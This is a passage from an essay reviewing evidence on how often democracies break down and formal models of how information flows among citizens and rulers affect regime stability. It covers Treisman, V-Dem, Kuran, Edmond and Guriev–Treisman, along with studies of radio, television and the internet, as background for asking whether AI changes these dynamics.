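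### How often democracies break down

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, is one of the main sceptics of the claim that democracy is in global crisis. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), he counted past breakdowns of democracy using several measures. Polity scores countries from −10 to +10 and counts those at 6 or above as democracies. Freedom House, a non-governmental organisation, rates countries as free, partly free or not free. The Lexical Index records whether countries meet electoral thresholds, such as competitive elections with universal suffrage.

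In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, coups account for 44 per cent of democratic breakdowns, incumbent takeovers for 49 per cent, and foreign invasion for most of the rest. In the Freedom House data, which begin in 1972, coups account for only 23 per cent and takeovers for 76 per cent. Takeovers have become the usual way for democracies to end, mainly because coups have become much rarer. Treisman found no historically unusual rise in takeovers.

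By V-Dem's measure, roughly 2.5 per cent of democracies broke down each year between 2000 and 2020. That rate is based on 40 breakdowns up to 2018 and seven more in 2019 and 2020, with about 90 democracies in the world at any time. Polity's figure of 22 breakdowns up to 2018 implies about half that rate.

The democratization rate takes more inference. Treisman writes that 19 V-Dem autocracies became democracies between 2000 and 2020, while 15 democracies became autocracies. These counts are smaller, apparently because they compare only each country's status in 2000 and 2020. If 47 democracies broke down and the number of democracies still rose by four, there must have been about 51 transitions to democracy. That is nearly 3 per cent of the world's 85 or so autocracies each year. At these rates, the two-state formula gives a long-run democratic share of about 54 per cent, compared with an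 actual share of 49 per cent in 2025.

The gap between 47 and 15 arises because about two thirds of the breakdowns either reversed by 2020 or happened in countries that had become democratic only since 2000. Some of these countries were surely close to V-Dem's threshold for democracy and crossed it after small changes. But many crossings in both directions seem not to last.

### Income and age

Treisman then used survival analysis to see which democracies last. A democracy with twice the income per person has about a 35 per cent lower risk of breakdown on the Polity measure and a 20 per cent lower risk on V-Dem's. Each extra percentage point of economic growth is associated with a 6 to 8 per cent lower risk. Older democracies also break down less often. Income and growth appear to protect against both coups and takeovers, which agrees with earlier work by Adam Przeworski and colleagues linking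 income to democratic survival.

Excluding foreign occupations, the richest democracy to fail in Treisman's data was Hungary in 2018, with an income of about $26,000 per person, and the longest-lived was Greece, which failed in 1915 after 52 years. By V-Dem's measure, 65 per cent of all breakdowns occurred in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000.

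These are correlations. When Treisman added state capacity, inequality and oil income to the models, the effect of income became statistically insignificant. Income and state capacity are so closely correlated that the data can't separate their effects. This hardly matters for forecasting, but it does matter for judging whether making a country richer would make its democracy safer.

Treisman also fitted models to data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity, and then predicted how many breakdowns would occur from 2000 to 2018. The table compares these predictions with what happened. It also gives the yearly risk for a country like the United States from his fuller models.

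| Measure | Breakdowns predicted, 2000–2018 | Actual breakdowns | Yearly risk for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 | 1 in 2,500 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Freedom House | 24 | 22 | 1 in 170 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 | 1 in 5 million |

On three measures, the number of democratic breakdowns since 2000 is almost exactly what we would expect given the poverty and weak states of many new democracies. This is evidence against the fifth premise of the argument about AI, because it leaves little for new information technology to explain. On V-Dem's measure, however, there were twice as many breakdowns as predicted. When Treisman added growth, democratic age and past breakdowns, the prediction rose to 46. The excess may therefore just reflect how fragile the newer democracies were, but V-Dem's data could also leave room for other causes.

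### The decline since then

V-Dem's latest figures are worse for democracy than those Treisman had. Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Because of borderline cases, the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95, so the autocracies' lead is well within the margin of error. The count of democracies peaked at 95 in 2016 and has since fallen by an average of slightly less than one a year.

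Many more countries are changing without switching regime type. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries as autocratizing (becoming less democratic, whatever their starting point) and 18 as democratizing. Both counts include only countries whose score on the Electoral Democracy Index has changed by at least 0.1 in total. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have already ceased to be democracies.

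The 54 per cent failure rate for declining democracies counts only declines still under way, so it does not measure the chance that a democracy will fail once it starts to decline. The list no longer includes countries that recovered, such as Brazil and Poland, or some where autocracy has settled in, such as Türkiye. Eight of the 13 listed democracies that have survived so far joined the list only in the last two years and may yet fail. The 70 per cent success rate that Nord and colleagues give for autocracies that begin to democratize has the same problem, since it comes from ten countries whose progress has not stalled so far.

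The size of the decline also depends on how countries are averaged. If every country counts equally, the level of democracy in 2025 was back to that of 1995, about 10 per cent below its peak. Weighted by population, it was back to that of 1978 and 30 per cent below its peak, largely because India and other populous countries have become less democratic. The weighted average is a better measure of how people live, but the unweighted one is better for studying whether regimes are stable, because each country is one case whatever its population.

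### The United States as a test

The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds civil liberties and checks on the executive to the electoral index, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues describe the 2025 drop as the largest one-year fall in the American series, which begins in 1789. The score for legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem no longer classifies the country as a liberal democracy.

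This does not refute Treisman's estimate of the risk that the United States would stop being a democracy, because V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy, close to the upper boundary of that category. The scores may not yet show the worst, though, because V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years. The 2025 score uses their ratings of the 2024 election, which they judged free and fair. Their 2026 ratings will cover the midterm elections.

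But the decline does count against part of his analysis. He wrote that the American risk was extremely low in all five of his models, and one of them covered the loss of liberal democracy as V-Dem defines it, which has now happened. The estimate was so low because of income, democratic age and neighbouring countries. These hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so something the model leaves out must have caused the decline.

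The estimate is also out of date, because it depends on a country's democracy score in the previous year. In the V-Dem model, each fall of 0.1 on the Electoral Democracy Index multiplies the risk by about 3.6. One such fall would raise the American figure from 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 390. The risk would still be low, but the country's wealth and age would be offsetting a much lower democracy score.

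Annual risks as small as 1 in 2,500 are hard to verify. Even if the true risk were 1 in 500, a group of 30 rich, old democracies would have a 5 per cent chance of going 50 years without a single breakdown. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously and uses them mainly for comparison. On Polity's data, for example, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to fail as the United States in 2018. Polity's team coded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, a decision Treisman rejects as inconsistent with its previous practice.

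### Have the raters become gloomier?

All these V-Dem figures depend on expert judgement. If experts read every year that democracy is in crisis, they may start to mark countries down for things they used to overlook. To avoid this, Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, used indicators that require less judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections. They found little evidence of a global democratic decline over the previous decade.

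The V-Dem team replied that it had found no evidence of the suspected bias. It also argued that the contrast between objective and subjective measures is overstated, because collecting seemingly objective data also requires judgement. To count killings of journalists, for instance, a researcher must decide who was a journalist and whether the killing was related to their work.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices, then examined the trend in the predictions. They found backsliding, but it started later and was milder than in some of the original indices. The average level of democracy had either stood still or declined modestly. Freedom House's ratings fitted the observable facts particularly badly.

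Neither kind of measure is enough by itself. In an electoral autocracy, the government can win comfortably for years without stuffing ballot boxes, because it controls most of the media and writes the electoral rules. Indicators that track election results register little of this, but they capture something experts may miss. Orbán lost in 2026 under a system that V-Dem had rated as autocratic for eight years. Perhaps the system was less closed than the label suggests, or the opposition was strong enough to overcome a steep disadvantage.

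In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng write that all sides of the dispute agree that some countries are backsliding. The dispute affects claims about trends more than claims about attractors. If experts everywhere began rating countries slightly more harshly, the world average would fall, but Norway's score would still have moved less than Argentina's.

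### Countries that turn back

Reversals are the nearest thing in the record to watching the marble after a push. Nord and colleagues use the term U-turn for a period of autocratization that gives way to democratization within five years. They list ten under way in 2025:

- Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland turned back before democracy broke down.
- Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia broke down and then restored democracy.
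- Benin broke down and has made only slight improvements since.
- Thailand was an autocracy throughout.

Recovery has been uneven. Guatemala's score is slightly above its level before the decline, but Poland's is still below its 2015 level. Zambia restored electoral democracy after its 2021 election but had slipped back into autocracy by 2025. Mauritius, one of Africa's longest-standing democracies, became a borderline autocracy in 2023, but its 2024 election started the fastest recovery on the list.

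Some countries also move towards democracy and then slide back. Nord and colleagues call this a bell-turn and count 20 countries currently going through one. Of these, 14 were democracies at some point in the episode, and only four still are. Myanmar liberalised in the 2010s until its army took over in 2021, and Burkina Faso's gains ended with a coup in 2022.

The two lists suggest that both democracy and autocracy can pull back countries that have moved away from them. This evidence is limited because researchers pick these cases after seeing that the countries turned back, and some countries would turn back even if regimes changed at random. A better test would take every country that suffered a setback of a given size and compare how many recovered with how many would be expected to recover by chance.

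The immediate cause of most of the recoveries towards democracy was the government's defeat in an election. This happened in Brazil, Poland, Botswana, Mauritius, Guatemala and Zambia, and then in Hungary. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's summary of the Hungarian election, Magyar's party won 55.3 per cent of the vote and 141 of 199 seats. Fidesz's share of the vote fell from 54 to 37 per cent. Magyar's party won a larger share of seats than of votes because of electoral rules that had earlier enlarged Orbán's victories.

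Whether Hungary returns to its earlier level of democracy is still open. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Kim Lane Scheppele (2026) thinks undoing the damage is harder than defeating Orbán, who left traps for his successor.

### Is electoral autocracy a place to stay?

Electoral autocracy has been the most common type of regime for most of the time since the Cold War, and 57 countries were electoral autocracies in 2025. That alone doesn't show that it is an attractor, because a type can stay common while individual countries pass through it, as long as new ones keep arriving.

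Countries have moved out of electoral autocracy in both directions. The number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025, mainly because electoral autocracies became harsher. Of the countries now becoming more autocratic, 14 started as electoral autocracies, and six of those have since become closed autocracies. Other countries became more democratic. The Seychelles, for example, was an electoral autocracy in 2012 and is now a liberal democracy. The historical maps fit this pattern, since the long-lasting autocracies on them were mostly one-party states and the stable zone in the middle had disappeared by the 1960s.

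Some electoral autocracies do last. Nord and colleagues consider the regimes in Russia and Türkiye stable, and Nicaragua's government has kept multiparty elections in name while eliminating nearly all opposition. So the category seems to include a few durable regimes and many that are changing into another kind of regime. For the second group, the important question about AI is which change it makes more likely. A government that can no longer win elections may try to stop holding real ones, and better surveillance would make that easier, but an opposition that can reach voters cheaply may win first.

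### What came before generative AI

Most of the present decline in democracy began before generative AI was in wide use. Autocratizing countries first outnumbered democratizing ones in 2012, and their number peaked at 50 in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. V-Dem's scores had started to fall by that year in 36 of the 44 countries now autocratizing. In the other eight, including the United States, the fall began later.

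Generative AI therefore can't have started most of these declines, though it may have deepened some of them. The timing doesn't rule out older forms of AI as a cause, such as the algorithms that rank social media feeds, which were already widespread in the 2010s.

The count of breakdowns also will not show soon whether AI is affecting the stability of democracies. At 2.5 per cent a year, about 22 of the world's 90 or so democracies would break down in a decade. Chance alone could easily make that 17 or 27, and 27 is also the number to expect if AI raised the rate by a fifth. A doubling to 45 would be hard to miss, but a smaller effect could take decades to show up in the totals.

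## How information keeps a government in power or removes it

For now, the case that AI affects regime stability depends mostly on how information affects governments. Three flows of information matter. Citizens learn about their rulers, for instance whether the finance minister is competent. They also learn about one another, including how many of their neighbours would join a protest. Rulers learn about citizens, such as what they want and who is organising.

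Each flow can support either democracy or dictatorship. Voters who discover that a minister is incompetent can remove the government without threatening democracy, while a dictator may be safe as long as the public believes the country is well run. If people expect that cancelling an election would bring a huge protest, the president probably won't cancel it. People who expect to protest alone stay at home, so a dictator needs few police. A government that knows what people want can provide it under either system, but a dictator can also use that knowledge to arrest organisers.

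### What citizens know about one another

People who dislike their government often hide it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means expressing a political view in public that differs from the one held in private. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used the idea to explain why some major revolutions surprise everyone. Two years later, Kuran applied the theory to the revolutions in Eastern Europe, which had surprised even the people who took part in them.

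In his model, each person weighs the discomfort of hiding a view against the danger of expressing it. The danger shrinks as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before that person joins. The table shows two societies of ten people, before and after one person becomes slightly bolder.

| Society | Thresholds | Number who protest |
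|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| A, after one threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| B, before | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| B, after one threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |

In society A, one person protests whatever happens, but the next two will join only if they see two protesters, so nobody follows. If one of them becomes willing to join a single protester, two people protest. The third person then joins, which brings in the fourth, and so on until only the most cautious person stays at home. In society B, the same change produces only two protesters, because the next person needs to see three.

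Before the change, A and B looked the same, with one dissident and nine apparently loyal citizens. Neither the police nor the citizens could have told them apart without knowing everyone's private threshold. The theory can therefore explain why a revolution was a surprise, but it can't predict the next one. It is also hard to test, because almost any outcome fits some set of thresholds.

Whether people reach their thresholds depends on how many protesters they can see, and a government or its opponents can change that number without changing anyone's opinion. If censors in society A hide the second protester from everyone else, the protest stops at two. A single convincing fake protester would make protest spread in the original society A, because both people with a threshold of 2 would think they saw two protesters.

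Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censorship in China is selective and prioritizes posts linked to collective action, according to *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026). Later studies found broader censorship, including of posts that challenge the Communist Party's primacy without calling for protest.

Repression also reduces the number of people seen protesting, but it can backfire. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model in which harsh repression makes protest rarer but more informative, because people who march despite the risk of prison show others how strongly they oppose the regime.

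People are sometimes less willing to protest when they expect others to. Davide Cantoni and colleagues told potential protesters in Hong Kong how many others planned to attend a march. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, apparently because they felt they weren't needed. Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* suggests how to reconcile this with Kuran's theory. People are tempted to leave the effort to others when a movement has a modest aim, but when it aims to topple the regime, failure is so dangerous that they mainly want to know that enough others will come. If this is right, a technology that makes turnout easier to predict could make ordinary demonstrations smaller and revolutions larger.

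Knowing that others are angry may also not be enough to make people protest. I may know that you oppose the government, and you may know that I do, but if neither of us knows that the other knows, we may both stay at home. Information is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A speech in a crowded square creates common knowledge, but sending each listener the same message privately doesn't. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that digital networks make it easier to learn that others are acting, but that feeds showing each person different posts remove the shared experience that creates common knowledge. The paper leaves open which effect is larger.

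### When a government can bias what people see

In Kuran's model, citizens can count the protesters, but in most uprisings people have to guess how strong the government is and how many others will act. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), by the economist Chris Edmond, models this situation with a government that can tamper with the evidence.

The government has a strength between 0 and 1 that only it knows, and it falls if the share of citizens who attack exceeds that strength. Citizens who attack gain 1 if the government falls, but lose, say, 0.4 either way. Suppose first that everyone knows the strength is exactly 0.5. Then either everyone expects an attack, so everyone attacks and the government falls, or nobody expects one, so nobody attacks and it survives.

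If each citizen instead sees only a noisy signal of the government's strength, citizens can no longer rely on shared expectations and have to judge from their own signal what others probably saw. This leaves one outcome, in which people attack if their signal is below some cutoff. When no one tampers with the signals and citizens have little prior knowledge, the government falls if its strength is below 1 minus the cost of attacking, which is 0.6 here.

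In Edmond's model, the government can also spend resources to bias every signal, making itself look stronger than it is. This works best when each signal is very precise, although one might expect it to work best when people's information is poor.

For example, suppose a government has a strength of 0.3 and citizens attack if their signal is below 0.5. The government adds a bias of 0.4, which raises the average signal from 0.3 to 0.7. The random errors in the signals are normally distributed.

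| Signals | Share who attack without bias | Share who attack with bias | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise (standard deviation 0.1) | 98% | 2% | Saves the government |
| Noisy (standard deviation 1) | 58% | 42% | The government falls anyway |

Precise signals are all close to the average, so the bias lifts nearly all of them over the cutoff, but noisy signals are so spread out that many remain below it whatever the government does.

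The example holds the cutoff fixed, but citizens in Edmond's model know that the government may be biasing their signals and choose the cutoff accordingly. They still can't undo the bias, because they don't know how large it is. Neither a government that will fall anyway nor a very strong one has reason to spend money on propaganda. The governments that spend the most are those that would otherwise narrowly lose power, and their signals look like those of stronger governments that spent little. Gehlbach and colleagues note that small manipulations can have large effects in this model, because each person who stays home gives others a reason to stay home.

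The effect of more information on a government's stability depends on whether existing sources become more precise or new sources appear. If the number of sources stays the same and each becomes precise enough, the government is harder to overthrow. If the number of sources grows, citizens are better informed overall, but the government also has more sources to bias. Edmond showed that the government is then easier to overthrow, unless controlling information has strong economies of scale.

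Economies of scale here mean that each additional source costs less to control than the last. A hundred newspapers are much harder to control than ten if a government has to bribe or threaten every editor separately, but when one office can filter everything on a network, controlling the hundredth source costs almost nothing and the extra precision helps the government. Governments can also cut the cost by getting private companies to do the work. Talgatova describes a study of Russia in which private media firms removed advertisements with anti-regime messages or calls to mobilise, even without an explicit order from the state. AI systems that read every post could lower the cost further. In this model, the cost of controlling one more source determines whether a larger supply of information threatens a dictator.

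A related model in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* (Sonin, 2025) supports the idea that good communication can help a censor. Citizens in the model learn from censored sources or from each other. Manipulation has less effect when news is difficult to get and little of it spreads between people. Easier access to news and more sharing would therefore extend the reach of manipulation, and the regime may benefit from targeting people at the edge of the network.

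These are theoretical results, and the real effects could be small. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) applies a related model to coups and simulates giving participants better information. The overall success rate hardly changed. The main difference was that slightly fewer coups drew many participants and still failed. The simulation holds everything else fixed, although better information often arrives with economic and political change. The result is some evidence against the fifth premise of the argument about AI, that the effect is large compared with other causes of regime change, but it may not carry over to elections or mass protests.

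### What citizens know about their rulers

Dictators spend heavily on propaganda that most of the audience knows to be biased. A model reviewed by Gehlbach and colleagues explains why this can still work. Suppose citizens think there is a 40 per cent chance that their leader is competent, and they will support a leader only if they think the chance is at least 50 per cent. State television always praises a competent leader. When the leader is incompetent, it gives praise two thirds of the time and admits failure one third of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a leader whom television praises is competent is

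0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5

This is just enough for citizens to support the leader. Television praises the leader 80 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3), so citizens support the leader 80 per cent of the time, even though the chance of competence is only 40 per cent and everyone knows exactly how biased television is. If television praised the leader every time, viewers would learn nothing, their estimate would stay at 40 per cent, and they would not support the leader. Propaganda therefore needs some truth to be effective. Bias also makes people less willing to watch, so the government loses part of its audience.

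*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) builds a larger theory on the same idea. An informational autocracy uses little open violence and survives mainly by convincing citizens that it governs well. In the model, a leader is either competent or incompetent. A small "informed elite" can see which, but ordinary citizens have to judge from their own living standards, state propaganda and what the elite tells them through independent media. If enough citizens conclude that the leader is incompetent, they rise up. The elite would also like to replace an incompetent leader but can't do it alone.

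An incompetent leader has four ways to survive:

- make the propaganda more convincing
- censor the independent media, so that the elite's messages don't arrive
- co-opt the elite, which means paying its members to keep quiet
- equip the police to put down an uprising.

All four cost money and are paid for by taxes, which lower living standards. People treat their living standards as evidence of how well the leader governs, so a leader who spends too much on appearing competent will make them poor enough to doubt that competence.

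The tools also affect one another's value. In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an earlier version of the theory, Guriev and Treisman found that censoring the elite and co-opting it with bribes are substitutes, since either one silences it. Both make propaganda more valuable, because nobody is left to contradict it. An incompetent dictator can then survive as long as economic shocks are not too large, and may gain a reputation for competence while living standards fall. The same country can also end up with either censorship or bribery, because members of the elite fail to coordinate.

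Whether manipulation is a better strategy than repression or good government depends on how large the informed elite is and how much attention the public pays to political messages. Guriev and Treisman relate both to economic development. Silencing a larger elite takes more resources, so an autocracy that relies on manipulation should become harder to maintain as more people become well informed. A technology that made citizens better informed would also make it harder to maintain, while one that reduced the resources needed to silence them would make it easier.

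### Has manipulation replaced violence?

The theory predicts that autocrats who can persuade will use less force. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2018) assembled a dataset on how autocrats keep control and found that violence had declined in recent autocracies. They also found that leaders had become more likely to conceal their repression, to imitate democratic institutions, and to talk about their performance instead of trying to inspire fear.

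Opinion surveys give some support to the theory of an informed elite. In democracies, highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government, but in the autocracies that Guriev and Treisman studied, they tend to be more critical of it and more aware of censorship. However, education affects many other things, including what people want from a government.

Newer evidence suggests that the decline in violence may not have lasted. V-Dem has found that torture is increasing, and closed autocracies have become more common since 2019. This is consistent with the earlier decline if violence fell until the 2010s and has since begun to return. Part of the earlier decline may also reflect governments hiding violence better. Talgatova cites two studies, one of them her own, which found that disguised repression can reduce public support for dissidents more than open repression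 does. Governments that learned this and hid their repression would appear less violent in any dataset based on public reports.

Researchers also disagree about whether persuasion replaces force. Guriev and Treisman treat propaganda as an alternative to repression, while Arda Gitmez, Pooya Molavi and Konstantin Sonin argue that the two support each other and often rise together. If propaganda replaces repression, AI that makes propaganda cheaper might produce autocracies that last longer but are less brutal. If the two rise together, it could increase both propaganda and repression. Talgatova concludes that the long-term effect of information control on regime stability is still unsettled.

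### What rulers know about citizens

To stay in power, even a brutal dictator needs to know what people want and who might rebel. Yet Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, observe that dictators almost always end up in an informational vacuum, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. The ministries and intelligence services that should inform them fail to do so, often because their structure prevents it. Preference falsification makes this worse, because people who hide their views from their neighbours also hide them from the government.

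Dictators have found several partial remedies, each of which carries some danger:

- A competitive election shows an autocrat how popular the regime is and how much it needs to concede. Gary Cox found that multiparty elections make the violent overthrow of autocrats less likely. But a bad result also shows everyone else that the regime is unpopular.
- Small local protests reveal grievances that are otherwise hard to discover, so it can be worth tolerating them. They may also spread.
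- A partly free press exposes lazy or corrupt local officials, but it can also make the public aware of how much discontent there is nationally. In one of the models that Gehlbach and colleagues review, dictators allow more press freedom when they have little oil or other resource income, because they then depend more on officials doing their jobs.

In each case, the ruler can learn about citizens only by letting them learn about the ruler or one another. Surveillance can let a ruler learn about public discontent without revealing it to citizens, because the findings can be kept secret. This is the main reason to ask what AI will do for autocrats who want to know more about their citizens.

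Elections and a free press also inform democratic governments, but the danger to the regime is much smaller. A prime minister who reads bad polls can change policy or lose the next election, and democracy survives either way. Information about citizens threatens democracy when an elected government uses it to weaken its rivals, for instance by harassing organisers or closing polling stations where the opposition is strong.

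### What makes an elected government obey the rules

A president usually commands the army and the police, so it isn't obvious why one who loses an election would leave. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) gives an answer that depends on what citizens expect of one another. Democracy is self-enforcing when leaders obey the rules because they would lose their position if they broke them.

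Suppose a president can take 3 units of income from either of two groups of citizens. Resisting costs each group 1 unit and succeeds only if both resist. The victims are willing to resist if the other group joins them, because they would pay 1 unit to save 3. But the other group would pay 1 unit and gain nothing, and the president can offer it a share of the takings to stay out. A president who can divide citizens like this can violate the rules indefinitely.

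The other group has a reason to help if it considers future attempts. If it has an even chance of being the next victim, abandoning the first group means an expected loss of 1.5 next time (half of 3), more than it would lose by resisting now. Both groups then resist, and a president who expects this does not try.

For this to work, the two groups have to agree on what counts as a violation. If one group sees closing a television station as an attack on democracy and the other sees it as normal law enforcement, they won't react together. Weingast's solution is a constitution or a pact between parties that states the limits in advance, so that everyone can recognise a violation and expect others to do the same.

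James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) gives elections a similar role. Citizens experience a government's performance differently, so they find it hard to agree on when it is bad enough to rebel against. But everyone can see when a scheduled election is not held. A missed election therefore gives them a public signal for coordinating protest. Holding elections also combines their separate judgements of the government.

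Subtle fraud weakens this protection because people can't be sure it happened. Fearon showed that independent organisations can restore the protection by observing elections and announcing what they find. Doubt also explains why incumbent takeovers tend to be gradual. A military coup is unmistakable, but a leader who changes the electoral law one year and the rules for appointing judges the next gives citizens no single moment to react to.

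### How many voters punish a violation

In a democracy, the easiest way to punish a leader is to vote for someone else. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested how many Americans would do so. In 2018, they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 people to each choose between two candidates in 16 hypothetical state legislative races. The candidates varied at random in party, policies, age, race and other characteristics. In some races, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore court rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

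An undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50 to 38.3 per cent. But many of the candidate pairs were unrealistic, because random assignment could produce, for example, a Republican with left-wing policies. In pairs that resembled real contests, the loss was only 3.5 points. About 13 per cent of respondents were willing to punish an undemocratic candidate when that meant voting against their own party. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely than violations of democratic principles.

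A loss of 3.5 points would still defeat a candidate who would otherwise win a two-way race with less than 53.5 per cent of the vote. It would not change the result in a safe seat, so voters are least able to check undemocratic behaviour where one party dominates.

Respondents tolerated undemocratic behaviour mainly because they cared more about other things, not because they failed to recognise it. In a survey one to three weeks earlier, the vast majority had correctly rated the same practices as undemocratic. Respondents punished undemocratic behaviour about four times as heavily when the candidates' policies differed little as when they strongly preferred one candidate's policies. They were also harsher on the other party than on their own, and this double standard was about equally strong among Democrats and Republicans.

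A real election gave a similar result. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post and could not react to the news. Graham and Svolik compared them with those who voted on election day and found that voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts. He won the election. The assault may have put people off for reasons unrelated to press freedom, so the comparison tests how voters respond to misconduct in general.

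John Carey and colleagues found much the same in a separate American experiment, where voters did punish undemocratic candidates but partisanship could outweigh the punishment. Svolik has since studied Europe as well. His article *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right*, mentioned in Democracy Paradox's interview *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), finds the problem concentrated on the right, as its title indicates. The double standard was equal across parties in the American data, but it may not be elsewhere.

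The experiments may overstate how much voters punish violations, because respondents read a plain description of each one beside the candidate's other positions, whereas real voters may never hear of it or may hear that it was justified. The experiments may also understate the punishment, because each description covered a single, fairly small violation by a state politician, and voters may react more strongly to a leader who has accumulated many.

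The results suggest that if AI informed voters about violations more accurately, few committed partisans would change their votes. Information that made the parties seem further apart could do more harm, because voters would feel they were giving up more by voting for the other side.

### Which flow affects which transition

Most of these models explain whether a government survives, not what replaces it. An uprising may replace one dictator with another, so a change that makes autocrats easier to overthrow will raise the democratization rate by less than the rate at which autocrats fall. The table shows whether each change would raise or lower the yearly transition rates if nothing else changed.

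| Flow | Change | Transition rate affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens about one another | People in an autocracy can see how many others oppose it (Kuran) | Democratization | Up, if protesters aim to topple the regime |
| Citizens about one another | Voters agree on what counts as a violation and expect others to react (Weingast, Fearon) | Breakdown, mainly by takeover | Down |
| Citizens about rulers and one another | An autocracy can bias additional sources at almost no cost (Edmond) | Democratization | Down |
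| Citizens about rulers | More people in an autocracy can judge how competent the leader is (Guriev and Treisman) | Democratization | Up, unless the leader turns to repression |
| Citizens about rulers | Voters see the parties' policies as further apart (Graham and Svolik) | Breakdown, mainly by takeover | Up |
| Rulers about citizens | An autocrat learns about discontent without making it public (Egorov and Sonin) | Democratization | Down |
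| Rulers about citizens | An elected government learns more about voters and opponents | Breakdown, mainly by takeover | Down if it responds to what they want, up if it uses the information against rivals |

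## What radio, television and the internet did to regimes

Radio, television and the internet each spread quickly but reached some places before others. Economists have used these differences in timing to measure each medium's effects, providing the kind of evidence needed to test models of information and regime survival. Most of this research concerns votes, protests and opinions within one country, so a medium's effect on the regime itself has to be inferred.

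### Radio in Germany

Radio reception depends on the distance to the transmitter and on the hills in between, which have little to do with local politics. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses this to compare German districts with good and poor reception before and after the Nazis took power.

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government used radio to broadcast political news that favoured it. Support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. After President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, the new government used the same stations to broadcast in its own favour. By the last competitive election, five weeks later, radio was helping the Nazis, and it went on to help them recruit party members.

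The effect also depended on what listeners already believed. Anti-Semitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but fewer to do so in places where anti-Semitism had historically been weak.

Radio therefore did not always push politics in the same direction. It didn't save the Weimar Republic, and there is little sign that it caused the breakdown, since Hitler was appointed while others still controlled the stations. It mattered more afterwards, when it made the new regime harder to remove. The speed of this change is a warning about centralised media in general, because when a democratic government builds one powerful channel to its citizens, whoever takes office next can use it too.

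### Television in Russia

In 1999, NTV was Russia's only national television channel independent of the government. About three quarters of the population could receive it, and which places had the signal was largely a matter of chance. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared places with and without the signal in that year's parliamentary election. Where people could watch NTV, the vote share of the government's party, Unity, was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' share was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower.

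This is a very large effect. If it held across the three quarters of Russians who could receive NTV, the channel reduced Unity's national vote share by nearly 7 points, and Unity won only about 23 per cent. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) found that the arrival of Fox News in American towns raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points. American voters had firmer party loyalties and many other sources of news, while Unity was a few months old and most Russian television supported it.

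NTV's influence didn't protect Russian democracy. Vladimir Putin, whom Unity supported, won the presidency in March 2000, and the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV a year later. A government has a strong reason to capture a medium that can reduce its vote by 7 points, so a large effect on one election can be a poor guide to the effect on the regime.

### The forecast about the internet

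Many people expected the internet to be harder for regimes to control than radio or television, because citizens could reach one another without going through a station. In 1989, Ronald Reagan predicted that "the David of the microchip" would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism. In 2000, Bill Clinton said that China's efforts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. In 2010, the political scientist Larry Diamond gave the idea its usual name, "liberation technology".

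Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, distinguish two ways the internet was expected to weaken autocracies. News from abroad would show people what freedoms they lacked, and cheap communication at home would help them organise. Enthusiasm peaked in 2011, when protesters used Facebook during the Arab Spring and *Time* named the Egyptian internet activist Wael Ghonim one of the world's 100 most influential people.

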